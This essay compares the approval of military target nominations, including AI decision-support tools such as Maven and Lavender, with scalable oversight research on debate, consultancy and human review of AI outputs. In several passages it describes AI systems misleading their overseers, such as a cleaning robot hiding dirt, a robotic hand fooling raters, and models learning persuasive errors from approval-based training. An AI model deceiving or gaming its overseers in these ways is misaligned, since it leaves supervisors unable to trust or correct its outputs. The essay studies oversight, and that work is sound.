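# Approving military targets as a case of overseeing outputs humans cannot verify

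## How targets are approved and what scalable oversight is

In military targeting, an armed force chooses what to attack and which weapon or other means to use. Before a planned strike, an authorized officer, called the approver here, accepts or rejects a target nomination. A nomination is a proposal to strike a named person, object or place, with the evidence offered for it. The approver has seldom collected that evidence and usually works from a summary of it. Software now does a growing share of the collecting and summarizing.

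Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose outputs the supervisor cannot reliably evaluate unaided. The term also covers proposed methods for doing so. It belongs to AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend. An officer reviewing a machine-assembled target nomination faces a similar problem to a researcher grading an answer too technical to check, because both have to vouch for something they cannot fully inspect.

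### How a planned target reaches the commander

The United States publishes much of its targeting procedure, so a reader can follow one target from start to finish. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes a cycle that begins with the commander's objectives and ends with an assessment of the strike. Suppose analysts begin to suspect that a warehouse holds missile parts, weeks before anyone would want to strike it.

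Any combatant command, military service or agency can nominate the warehouse as a target. Analysts then open an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages with the intelligence, planning and legal information about it. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), the folder needs a description, a statement of what the building does for the adversary and why that matters, the effect planners expect from striking it, any civilian concerns nearby, the sources, and imagery that marks the boundary. The command runs an independent quality check. If the folder passes, the warehouse becomes a candidate target; otherwise the folder goes back to the nominator with reasons.

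The next step is vetting, which checks whether the intelligence is accurate. The command sends the folder to the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles imagery and maps. Each agency reviews nine elements, including the location, function and sourcing, and votes to concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. Agencies vote only on accuracy within their own discipline, not on whether the building should be attacked. An agency with no relevant expertise or intelligence must abstain and give that as the reason. The 2016 standards allow ten working days for a routine answer and 48 hours for an urgent one, with about twenty candidates per session. The staff may not record a missing vote as an abstention and must tell whoever validates the target that it is missing.

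The importance of vetting is less settled than this process suggests. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that it "cannot be overstated" and advised commanders against skipping vetting, though they were allowed to. Two years later they described vetting as optional and said it should not be required for every target because the agencies cannot cope with the volume. Commanders are to reserve it for targets that they think analysts may have mischaracterised, or that may serve civilians as well as the enemy. This is a sensible way to ration experts if the commander can tell in advance which target folders are likely to be wrong. Whether or not vetting is required, a vote to nonconcur does not bind the commander.

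Validation is a separate step that tests whether striking the warehouse would be lawful and would serve the commander's aims. A military lawyer advises on the law of war and on any restrictions the strike should carry. The joint force commander makes the decision but can delegate it to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. The warehouse officially becomes a "target" only after validation, when it goes onto the joint target list, or onto a restricted list if conditions apply. Each command also limits how old the supporting intelligence may be. If a target's intelligence passes that limit, the target comes off the list until someone vets and validates it again.

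The warehouse is now valid for planning, but nobody has scheduled a strike. A component of the force, such as the air component, then picks it from the list and nominates it for attack in a given period. (US doctrine also uses "nomination" for the original proposal.) Staff merge the components' nominations into one prioritized draft list.

Specialists meanwhile work out which munition would be effective and prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm each weapon under consideration would do to civilians and property around the aimpoint. The Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a decision based on the estimate alone. If the expected harm exceeds a threshold set for the theatre, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimate covers the warehouse's surroundings, and the specialists who prepare it assume that the folder identifies the warehouse correctly.

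Target folders are long, so component staff write target briefs that summarise them. Planners then build a briefing on the whole plan that explains why they chose these targets. A joint targeting coordination board, usually under the deputy commander or the head of operations, reviews the draft list. Approving the list is the last of five items on the doctrine's sample agenda for that board. The commander normally hears a summary of the plan and then approves, rejects or changes the list. For our warehouse, the commander sees one line on that list and perhaps a slide, based on a brief that summarises the folder, which is itself based on the original reporting.

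After approval, planners in the striking unit work out the details, and the force is supposed to confirm that the target is still at the location given in its folder and still worth hitting. The combat assessment after the strike has four parts: damage to the target, weapon performance, collateral damage, and a recommendation on whether to strike again. No separate part covers whether the building ever held missile parts.

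Targets found during operations go through the same stages much faster. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same rigour but accept less detail. They consider a target fully developed once there is enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements for striking it.

In the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026), students still learn nomination, vetting, validation and prioritisation in that order, then produce a mock board briefing for a commander's approval. The syllabus cites a newer edition of the target standards, so details such as the ten-day deadline may have changed. No lesson title or objective in the two-week course mentions AI.

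### What decision-support systems add

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions but does not itself carry out the strike. Militaries have had such tools since the 1970s. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces the change from decision trees that engineers wrote by hand to models that learn from data. These include image models that detect vehicles, signal-analysis models that process intercepted calls and radar returns, and language models that draft briefings. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) sorts the tools' outputs into descriptions (flagging a building as relevant), predictions (forecasting where troops will move) and prescriptions (recommending a strike).

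Software could therefore be involved at any stage of targeting the warehouse. A model might notice the trucks, link them to a phone intercept, write the functional description and rank the building above forty others. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical case in which analysts receive a ranked target list with confidence levels, sourcing and collateral damage estimates already attached, and then ask the system for strike options. An officer still authorises the attack, but they object that the system has already framed the officer's choice. The technical failures they list come from experiments with frontier models, and they argue only that such failures could plausibly also occur in military use.

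The Maven Smart System is one of three systems that come up often in this debate. Palantir builds it for the US military, and it grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project to analyse drone video automatically. It puts sensor feeds and intelligence on a shared map, where staff can identify possible targets and pair them with weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention reports that it incorporates Anthropic's language model Claude.

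The other two systems, Gospel and Lavender, are Israeli. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures to strike. The magazine *+972* reported in 2024 that Lavender scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. One source said officers spent about twenty seconds on each name. The Israeli military says Lavender is only a database for cross-checking intelligence and denies using AI to identify militants.

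Much about these tools remains secret. Wood and colleagues acknowledge that they extrapolate where details are classified, and they complain that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutiny. Claims about what a given system does inside a headquarters therefore deserve some caution, whichever side makes them.

### The duty to verify, and the directive that stops short

The main legal rule on checking a target is in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and does not include civilians or anything under special protection. They must also call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. The United States has signed but not ratified the protocol, and Israel has not joined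 it, but the International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the duty to verify is customary law and binds every state.

How much this rule requires depends on the word "feasible". When Britain ratified the treaty, it interpreted the word as what is practicable in the circumstances at the time, including military considerations. The rule therefore sets no minimum number of sources and no minimum time. It puts the duty on people but leaves open how far they may rely on a machine to fulfil it. Blanchard and Bruun argue that the distinctive legal problem with decision-support systems is that a person who relies too heavily on the software when making a legal assessment can end up passively approving its recommendations. It is hard to say at what point that person has stopped verifying.

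US policy on autonomy in weapons does not cover programs that only recommend targets. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, governs autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further operator action once activated, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, and it requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A program that recommends a warehouse as a target is not a weapon in this sense, because it releases no munitions and a person must act on its recommendation before a strike occurs.

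Rosen and Anderson-Samways call it a flawed presumption that such tools preserve human judgment merely because they shape the use of force rather than execute it. Blanchard and Bruun take a milder view. They argue that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill directly, while one by a decision-support system does harm only if somebody acts on it, though in practice the difference can blur depending on how a force uses the tool. The directive's boundary still has some merit, because nominations written by software outside the directive remain subject to the validation and legal advice described above.

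The gap was still open when Rosen and Anderson-Samways wrote their memo, after Congress had passed the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 and US forces had used such systems in Iran. The act provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models. The memo also recommends updating Directive 3000.09 to name one accountable person for each engagement, preserve logs and reasoning traces, and require operators to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage of the cycle. But the memo itself says that people under time pressure struggle to verify these recommendations independently, and requiring careful review does not give them the means to do so. Perhaps for that reason, Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to invest in scalable oversight.

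### Scalable oversight

The term "scalable oversight" comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot. Its owner wants an office that would still satisfy them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend hours inspecting after every training run. The owner instead relies on a quick check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot that learns from that signal may learn to hide the dirt. Amodei and colleagues asked how to make a system respect the parts of its objective that take too many resources to evaluate often during training.

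They also proposed a testable version of the problem, called semi-supervised reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more. In their version, the system sees its reward on only a small fraction of its attempts, but the researchers score it on all of them. To do well, it has to infer from the few scores it sees how the grader would have scored the rest.

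In the 2016 problem, a person could judge the office correctly with enough time, but the time required was the obstacle. Researchers have since extended the term "scalable oversight" to cover systems that may outperform their supervisors at the task, where more time might not help. They generally use "judge" to mean the person or weaker model that must accept or reject an output. Three families of methods for helping the judge matter most here.

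Decomposition splits a question that is too hard to check into smaller questions that a person can check, and builds the overall answer from the smaller answers. It depends on the question dividing into parts that can be answered separately, and on small errors not accumulating when the answers are combined.

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge who knows less than they do. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018, on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

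Spot-checking means examining a sample of outputs closely to judge the rest. How much it reveals depends on how the supervisor picks the sample and on how rare the serious errors are.

All of these methods can be used either to train a system or to decide whether to act on a single output. Debate, for example, began as a training method, but a judge could also hear two systems argue over one decision without training either of them afterwards. Amodei and colleagues were writing about training, where the system learns from the judge's verdicts. One mistaken verdict among thousands does little damage there, but a consistent error does a lot, since the system can learn to exploit it. When the judge is deciding whether to act on a single output, a mistake takes effect at once, even if the judge is usually right. Success in training is therefore weak evidence that a method will work for individual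 decisions.

The approver decides on the output. Rejecting the warehouse keeps it off this week's list, but unless someone passes the rejection back to the developers, the software will keep nominating warehouses as before.

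## Where the approver's position matches the alignment problem and where it differs

A commander may be unable to verify that the warehouse holds missile parts for any of four reasons: the evidence exists but hasn't reached the commander, the commander has it but no time to review it, interpreting it takes a skill the commander lacks, or the evidence collected so far doesn't settle what is in the building. Each problem has its own remedy. Alignment theory has concentrated on the lack of skill, which is probably the least important of the four for an approver.

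### Four reasons a person cannot verify an output

Alignment researchers call withheld evidence "partial observability". *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) surveys a common training method in which people rate a model's outputs. It cites the example of a robotic hand that researchers trained to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, so the hand learned to move in front of the object, which looked the same to them as reaching for it.

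In targeting, evidence is lost in more ordinary ways. Each summary between the target folder and the commander's slide leaves something out, and software can drop material even earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Epistemic Delegation* (2026) describes how data passes through a platform, such as Palantir's, that filters and ranks it before any officer sees it. An officer can ask for a missing document only if they know it exists.

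Time is a separate obstacle, because someone who has all the evidence may not have time to go through it. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used a set of questions about short stories that most readers answered wrongly when they had 45 seconds with the story, and that every reader answered correctly with unlimited time. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Who is responsible when an AI weapon pulls the trigger?*, US Central Command claimed to have struck more than a thousand targets within 24 hours during the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. Several officers may have shared the approvals, and planners may have vetted many of the targets long before, so the figure doesn't measure how long anyone spent on each target. Still, that pace leaves little time to re-examine a doubtful target on the day.

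The survey treats shortages of time and evidence as tractable but calls lack of skill a fundamental problem, since people can judge a hard task badly even with perfect information and plenty of time. In one experiment it cites, people with no time limit missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries. Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, expect a similar problem in the military, with AI proposing campaign plans that commanders cannot understand, much as Go masters at first mistook a winning move by the program AlphaGo for an error.

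Sometimes nobody has the answer yet. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, points out that an operator can check a model's "tank" label against the sensor data but cannot know beforehand whether a plan will work. In a companion commentary, *From Reliability to Fit* (2026), he borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help find, and mysteries, such as an enemy's intentions, which have no objectively correct answer. Whether the warehouse holds missile parts is a puzzle, because there is a right answer. But if the sensors recorded only the outside, the trucks and the phone intercept may fit missile parts and tractor parts equally well.

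In practice these reasons overlap. A folder the commander has no time to open might as well be withheld, and the survey makes the same point about raters. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which is about scientists working with AI, adds that even experienced researchers can lose track of which statements came from evidence and which the AI suggested. A target brief that mixes reported sightings with a model's inferences could easily cause the same confusion.

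### Why alignment theory centres on skill

Theories of scalable oversight usually start with a rule that gives the right answer, *A*(*x*), for every input *x*. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) describes the standard assumption that people find *A* hard to compute and an AI finds it easy. The original 2018 work on debate assumed that the human judge could solve only problems in the class P, which a computer can solve in a manageable number of steps. It assumed that the AI could solve even the hardest problems in PSPACE, which need a manageable amount of memory but may take astronomically many steps. Strictly speaking, the judge lacks time, but an extra week would not help, so for practical purposes the judge lacks the skill.

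The judge in this theory sees all of *x*, while an approver sees only part of it, *s*(*x*). Suppose one warehouse holds missile parts and another holds tractor parts, but the approver sees the same slide for both. Then *s*(*x*) is the same but *A*(*x*) differs, so no judge working from the slide, however capable, can be right about both. The force can show the approver more if the missing part of *x* is in a folder or a database, but if no sensor captured it, even showing everything the force has would not be enough.

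An approver's lack of skill is less of a problem in targeting, because the force usually employs people who have the skill. If the commander can't read a radar image, an imagery analyst can. Alignment researchers, by contrast, worry about outputs that no person can judge. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) covers an intermediate case, in which each expert knows one narrow field and can only rule answers out. A cardiologist, for example, can say that an illness is not heart disease without knowing what it is. US vetting already works a little like this, since an agency can dispute a claim in its own discipline without knowing what the building is.

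The two fields' problems overlap. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where the term "scalable oversight" began, the problem was a shortage of time. Some alignment questions also remain unsettled for everyone. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers cannot safely put a very advanced AI where it could do serious harm and watch whether it does, so they have to judge from indirect tests. And if Hill and Blair are right about machine-made campaign plans, commanders will face the skill problem too. When the target is a single building or vehicle, though, the other three reasons seem to explain most of the difficulty.

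This affects which methods are worth borrowing, and the experiments resemble targeting more closely than the theory does. Michael and colleagues needed judges who knew less than the debaters, so they hid the story from the judges. This made the questions hard because the judges lacked evidence, rather than time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, avoided this by giving the debaters no privileged information and recruiting judges with no expertise in the subject. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested language models as judges in both situations and found that debate clearly beat unaided judging only where the judge could not see the source article. This result is mixed for supervising superhuman systems but more encouraging for targeting,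 where evidence is normally hidden from the approver.

But Kenton and colleagues also found that debate did worse than giving the judge the article. So before a force builds anything elaborate, it should ask whether the approver, or someone working for the approver, could look at the underlying imagery. When time is the constraint, more evidence makes the problem worse, so a useful method has to direct the reviewer to the few claims or targets most worth checking. When the facts are unsettled, two systems arguing over the same intercept can show that it is weak evidence but not what is in the warehouse, so someone has to collect more intelligence or wait.

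Outcomes can also help with later cases. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes training a model to forecast events that have already happened, while hiding everything dated after the forecast. The scorer then uses evidence the model could not have had. This method suits unsettled questions well, provided somebody records how each one turned out.

### The approver as the judge in consultancy

Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy as a comparison for debate. A consultant reads a story and defends an assigned answer, which is correct half the time. The judge, who has not read the story, sees the consultant's arguments and the short quotations the consultant selects, asks questions, and decides when to stop.

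Targeting corresponds fairly directly to consultancy. The approver is the judge, and the raw intelligence is the story. The software and the staff who turn its output into a briefing are the consultant, and the images and intercept excerpts on the slide are the selected quotations. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, likewise treat ordinary use of language models as consultancy, with one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Researchers designed consultancy as a worst case that a good method should beat, and human judges in the original experiment did worse with it than with debate.

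Consultancy experiments differ from target approval in some details. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so the judge starts with no reason to favour either answer. Nominations are presumably right more than half the time, but an approver may not know how much more. The consultant also knowingly defends false answers, whereas a decision-support system puts forward whatever its model scored highly. A closer match is the variant Kenton and colleagues call open consultancy, in which the AI chooses which answer to argue for.

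The approver is worse off than the judges in Michael and colleagues' study in two respects. The judges could keep asking questions, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. A commander can question the staff, but the staff may have nothing to offer beyond a score from the software. The judges also learned the correct answer after every session so that they could improve, whereas US combat assessment has no separate step that would tell an approver whether a decision was correct.

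### Deception, irreversibility and ground truth

Alignment researchers fear that a system will learn to deceive its judge, as the office-cleaning robot might by hiding the dirt. A system can mislead its judge without intending to. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval leaves behind the errors reviewers are least likely to catch.

In war, the more obvious deceiver is the enemy, who tries to fool the sensors. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes formal debate protocols in which the judge can consult an "oracle", which stands for human judgment or outside feedback such as sensor observations. The protocols guarantee a verdict that is correct relative to the oracle. If an inflatable missile launcher fools the camera, an honest system will report a launcher and an honest opponent will agree. Quotations raise the same difficulty.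 Michael and colleagues' software certified each quotation as a verbatim extract, and judges could safely treat it as ground truth because nobody had planted false passages in the story. A verbatim quotation from an intercepted message is less safe, because the enemy may have staged the message.

Even a perfectly honest targeting system could nominate an enemy's decoy. The alignment problem also remains. If developers retrained a system on which nominations officers had approved, it would learn what officers approve, and its persuasive errors might then be hard to distinguish from an enemy's decoys.

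Mistakes in training are also easier to reverse than mistaken strikes. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. Their argument depends on low stakes, meaning that the most harm any single decision can do, multiplied by the delay before retraining, is small compared with everything of value at stake. A strike fails this condition on both factors, because one decision can kill everyone in a building and the delay lasts until somebody discovers the error, which may never happen.

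This contrast holds between a strike and routine training, but not between war and alignment generally. Bowkis and colleagues stress that the most advanced AI also lacks safe feedback, since an overconfident safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone noticed the mistake. Refusing a strike can also be irreversible, because a mobile launcher may be gone next week, though the warehouse will probably still be there.

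One advantage of targeting is that its central question usually has an answer that does not depend on the judge's opinion. Zhang and colleagues observe that formal work on debate treats human judgments as defining what is correct. In their own model, every statement is already true or false, the reviewer can be wrong, and neither side can look up the answer during the review. This model fits vetting well, because the warehouse either holds missile parts or does not, however the agencies vote. It fits validation less well, because no later inspection can prove whether the expected civilian harm was acceptable for the military gain. An approver therefore both estimates a fact and exercises authority, and oversight methods that improve the estimate may not improve how that authority is used.

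### Have commanders ever been able to check?

Some critics think AI has made a real estimate impossible. Responsible Statecraft calls the basis of a machine-made targeting decision "by design unknowable" to the commanders who authorise it, the lawyers who assess it and the courts that might later rule on it. A deep learning model produces a score from hundreds of millions of parameters, with no chain of inference that anyone can read, so the officer is approving a decision on grounds they cannot inspect. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed* argues that black-box systems are a liability to commanders because commanders answer for the legality of a strike.

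One reply is that commanders have always relied on analysts they could not check. As background to a warning about private firms, a Small Wars Journal article says that military decisions are "never made from raw reality" and that intelligence staffs long produced the maps and assessments that software now helps to produce. A commander who reads "assessed as missile storage" cannot inspect a human analyst's intuition either. David Deptula, who planned attacks for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the US military has long used automation in targeting and that what matters is whether commanders keep appropriate judgment over the use of force. *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means*, a LessWrong essay written after the strike at Minab in Iran, noted that human analysts, lawyers and commanders had all approved the target even though open satellite imagery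 showed it was civilian.

The reply is right that full inspection was never the standard, but it is weaker as a defence of any particular system. The human failures at Minab are a reason to distrust the human checks, and hardly a reason to add an opaque component to them. Relying on an expert also involves more than taking their word. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that legislatures can delegate to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor the experts, assess their performance and take the power back. A commander can do roughly the same with an analyst by asking what an assessment is based on, remembering how earlier ones turned out, and replacing the analyst if necessary.

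Software could meet some of these conditions better than a person does. Testers can run a model on thousands of old cases, more than any analyst would work through, provided that somebody knows the right answers. Withdrawing the software's authority is easy in principle but gets harder once a headquarters depends on the platform. Hill and Blair accept that explanation will fail and want trust to come from results. Their example is General Sherman, who in 1863 thought Ulysses Grant's plan for taking Vicksburg was reckless but followed it because he trusted Grant. The plan worked, but one success picked out in hindsight is weak support for a general policy, and Sherman's trust came from knowing Grant personally.

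Whether Responsible Statecraft's objection holds depends on the evidence supplied with the nomination. Zhang and colleagues distinguish transparency, which means seeing how a model reached its answer, from verifiability, which means being able to check the claim itself. If software flags the warehouse and supplies a clear photograph of missile parts going in, an officer can examine the photograph and ignore how the model found it, so the basis for the strike can be known. But if the nomination is a person's name and a score, as in the disputed reports about Lavender, the officer has nothing to check except the score, and the objection holds, as it would against an analyst who supplied only a number.

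### What a review adds

Whether the nominations come from analysts or from software, it is possible to say exactly how much a review improves them. Let *e* be the share of nominations that are wrong before the review. Reviewers reject a share *d* of the wrong nominations and a share *f* of the right ones. The share of wrong nominations among those they approve is then

$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d)+(1-e)(1-f)}$$

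The error rate among approved targets is the number of wrong nominations approved divided by the total number approved. If 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and reviewers reject half of the wrong ones and a tenth of the right ones, they approve 50 wrong nominations and 810 right ones. About 5.8% of the approved targets are then wrong, compared with 10% of the nominations.

If *d* equals *f*, the share stays at 10% however many nominations the reviewers turn down. A board that rejects half of all nominations at random looks strict, but it halves the number of right strikes as well as wrong ones, and the wrong ones return if planners refill the list from the same source. The share falls only if *d* is greater than *f*, because the review multiplies the odds that a nomination is wrong by (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*), whatever those odds were at the start.

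With 10% of nominations wrong at the start, the results look like this:

| Wrong nominations rejected (*d*) | Right nominations rejected (*f*) | All nominations rejected | Wrong among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 14% | 5.8% |
| 92% | 10% | 18% | 1.0% |
| 14% | 14% | 14% | 10% |
| 10% | 30% | 28% | 12.5% |

To cut the share of wrong nominations on the list from 10% to 1%, reviewers have to catch about nine in ten of the wrong ones while rejecting only one in ten of the right ones. If they reject a larger share of the right nominations than of the wrong ones, the list's error rate rises.

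Adding checks does not automatically widen the gap between how often false claims fail and how often true ones do. Zhang and colleagues point out that each further check gives both kinds of claim another chance to fail. Each check also detects only some kinds of error. According to *Signals in the Noise* (2026), officers in the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza mainly confirmed a demographic characteristic. This check can catch a name that is wrong in that respect, but for every other kind of error it is no more likely to reject a wrong name than a correct one.

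In the Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions*, Michael Santoro doubts that the gap can be large under fire. He argues that a reviewer with no more information than the system, and less time to process it, cannot reliably override it. He proposes that commanders set the balance between missed threats and civilian harm when they design the system, and that operators watch for signs that the whole system is drifting. His argument is persuasive when the reviewer and the system have the same information, but it applies less to a reviewer who can open a recent satellite image that the system never received. Still, the open consultancy result is a warning, because Kenton and colleagues' judges were equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen the right answer or the wrong one, which in these terms means that *d* equalled *f*.

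An outsider cannot tell from the rejection rate how much reviewers reduce the error. In the table, reviewers who nearly halve it and reviewers who do not reduce it at all both reject 14% of nominations. To tell them apart, someone has to establish which nominations were wrong without relying on the evidence the reviewers used.

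## How reviewers respond to machine recommendations, and what speed does to them

Experimenters decide in advance which recommendations will be wrong, so they can tell a good reviewer from a merely strict one. They look for automation bias, which is following a machine's recommendation when it is wrong and so letting wrong targets onto the list, and for algorithm aversion, which is rejecting a recommendation when it is right and so keeping right targets off.

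Researchers who showed algorithms' recommendations to cadets and soldiers have mostly found reluctance or indifference. Critics of military AI, however, mostly fear automation bias. The AI researcher Heidy Khlaaf, for example, told Democracy Now! that people are prone to accept an algorithm's recommendations without corroborating them. Accounts from Gaza come much closer to what she describes than the research findings do.

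### When reviewers can see for themselves

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public. Each person looked at ten aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy, based on the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. They had seven or ten seconds. In most rounds an adviser then recommended an answer, and the person could keep or change their own. The researchers presented the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They randomized whether the advice was right.

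The cadets took part in May 2025. The public sample came from a 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which the researchers narrowed to people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%). By the researchers' count, cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, so both groups seemed far more likely to reject good advice than to follow bad advice.

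These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because each denominator also includes trials where the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues modelled only the trials with wrong advice, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time, about twice the headline figure, and the public 18.2%.

The aversion figure is less reliable. Kahn and colleagues count advice as followed only if the person switched to match it. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in about 44% of rounds, there should be roughly 519 trials with advice. They report 516, so their count probably includes rounds in which the advice agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and then received correct advice had nothing to change, and may have been counted as averse. That would explain an odd result, because about half the advice was correct and 229 rejections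 would otherwise mean that cadets refused nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

The definition also misses some errors. A cadet who first gave a wrong answer and then received advice that matched it did not switch, and so does not count as biased, even though an officer in the same position would approve the wrong target.

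For target approval, the rounds that the researchers excluded from their analysis of bias matter more than the ones they counted. In these harder rounds, they hid one of the three identifying features completely, so nobody could check the advice against the picture. They reasonably excluded them because they wanted to catch people following advice that was visibly wrong. The 3.9% therefore applies to people who could look at the aircraft themselves, but a commander who has one line on a list and a slide is in the position of the cadets in the excluded rounds.

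Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training in AI and decision-making may explain the cadets' better results, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The difference between the groups remained when the researchers controlled for practice scores, which supports their explanation.

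I would be less persuaded by another of their findings.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, whether it was an AI or a human. But advice from the "well tested" adviser was no more likely to be right. Kahn and colleagues read the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust, which it would be if the description were accurate. The cadets were responding to an assurance about the system, and a manufacturer's unfounded assurance might have worked just as well.

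Australian researchers found that trainee officers paid even less attention to the machine. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainees 12 short video clips each. The trainees played the gunner of a remote-controlled weapon protecting a patrol, and were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. In some clips a stranger carried a rifle, and in others a camera or phone. Some clips had labels like those image-recognition software puts on objects, and the researchers deliberately made some of them wrong.

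Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on whether trainees decided correctly, though correct labels could have prevented many mistakes. If the researchers' model is a standard logit, its coefficients imply that trainees viewing the sharper footage in one series decided correctly about nine times in ten when the stranger had a rifle but only about three times in ten when the stranger had a camera. Most of those mistakes would have been shots at somebody who posed no threat.

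Dobos and colleagues warned the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. With only 81 participants, the study could also have missed a modest effect. Still, its results fit with those from West Point in that people who can see the object themselves tend to trust their own eyes, even when they misjudge what they see.

### When reviewers have to take more on trust

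*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the study closest to real target approval. In two experiments, 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting interface. They showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what is apparently the same study, which he ran with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detail.

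Judging by a reader's comment on Schneier's (2026) blog post *AI for Military Support*, which reproduces the study's abstract, "more detail" meant three pieces of source data for each strike. The commenter also wrote that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes.

The details may have raised approval without improving anyone's judgment. The abstract describes the resulting evaluations as more thoughtful, but a smaller gap between human and machine sources does not establish that. For example, officers might approve 60% of the software's nominations without source data and 75% with it. If the extra approvals contain the same proportion of wrong nominations as before, the list has grown by a quarter and is no more accurate. To test whether the details help, researchers would need to plant wrong nominations and see whether officers rejected those in particular.

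The details would also have to be relevant to the error. Three accurate facts about a man's phone contacts can make a nomination look solid without establishing whether he is a fighter. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations that are too simple or too hard to follow can make misplaced trust more likely.

Shereshevsky says the team found no evidence of automation bias, which is a useful correction to the assumption that officers always defer to software. But this finding is based on a comparison with trust in human analysts, so participants could have trusted the machine less than they trusted an analyst and still have trusted it too much.

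*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people can supervise an AI that is right most of the time, but not always, on subjects they do not know. The participants were civilians, and the task did not involve weapons. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language, and each had two possible answers.

In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each, then talked to a language model and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's answer was right for three in four. People improved from 55% correct to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's answer every time. Half of them had read arguments for both answers before the conversation. That made them more accurate when the model was wrong, though not significantly more accurate overall.

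The second study gave reviewers much more time and outside evidence. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers worked through 48 questions. For each one, they read an answer and argument from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They were right about 74% of the time, roughly what they would have scored by agreeing with GPT-4 every time.

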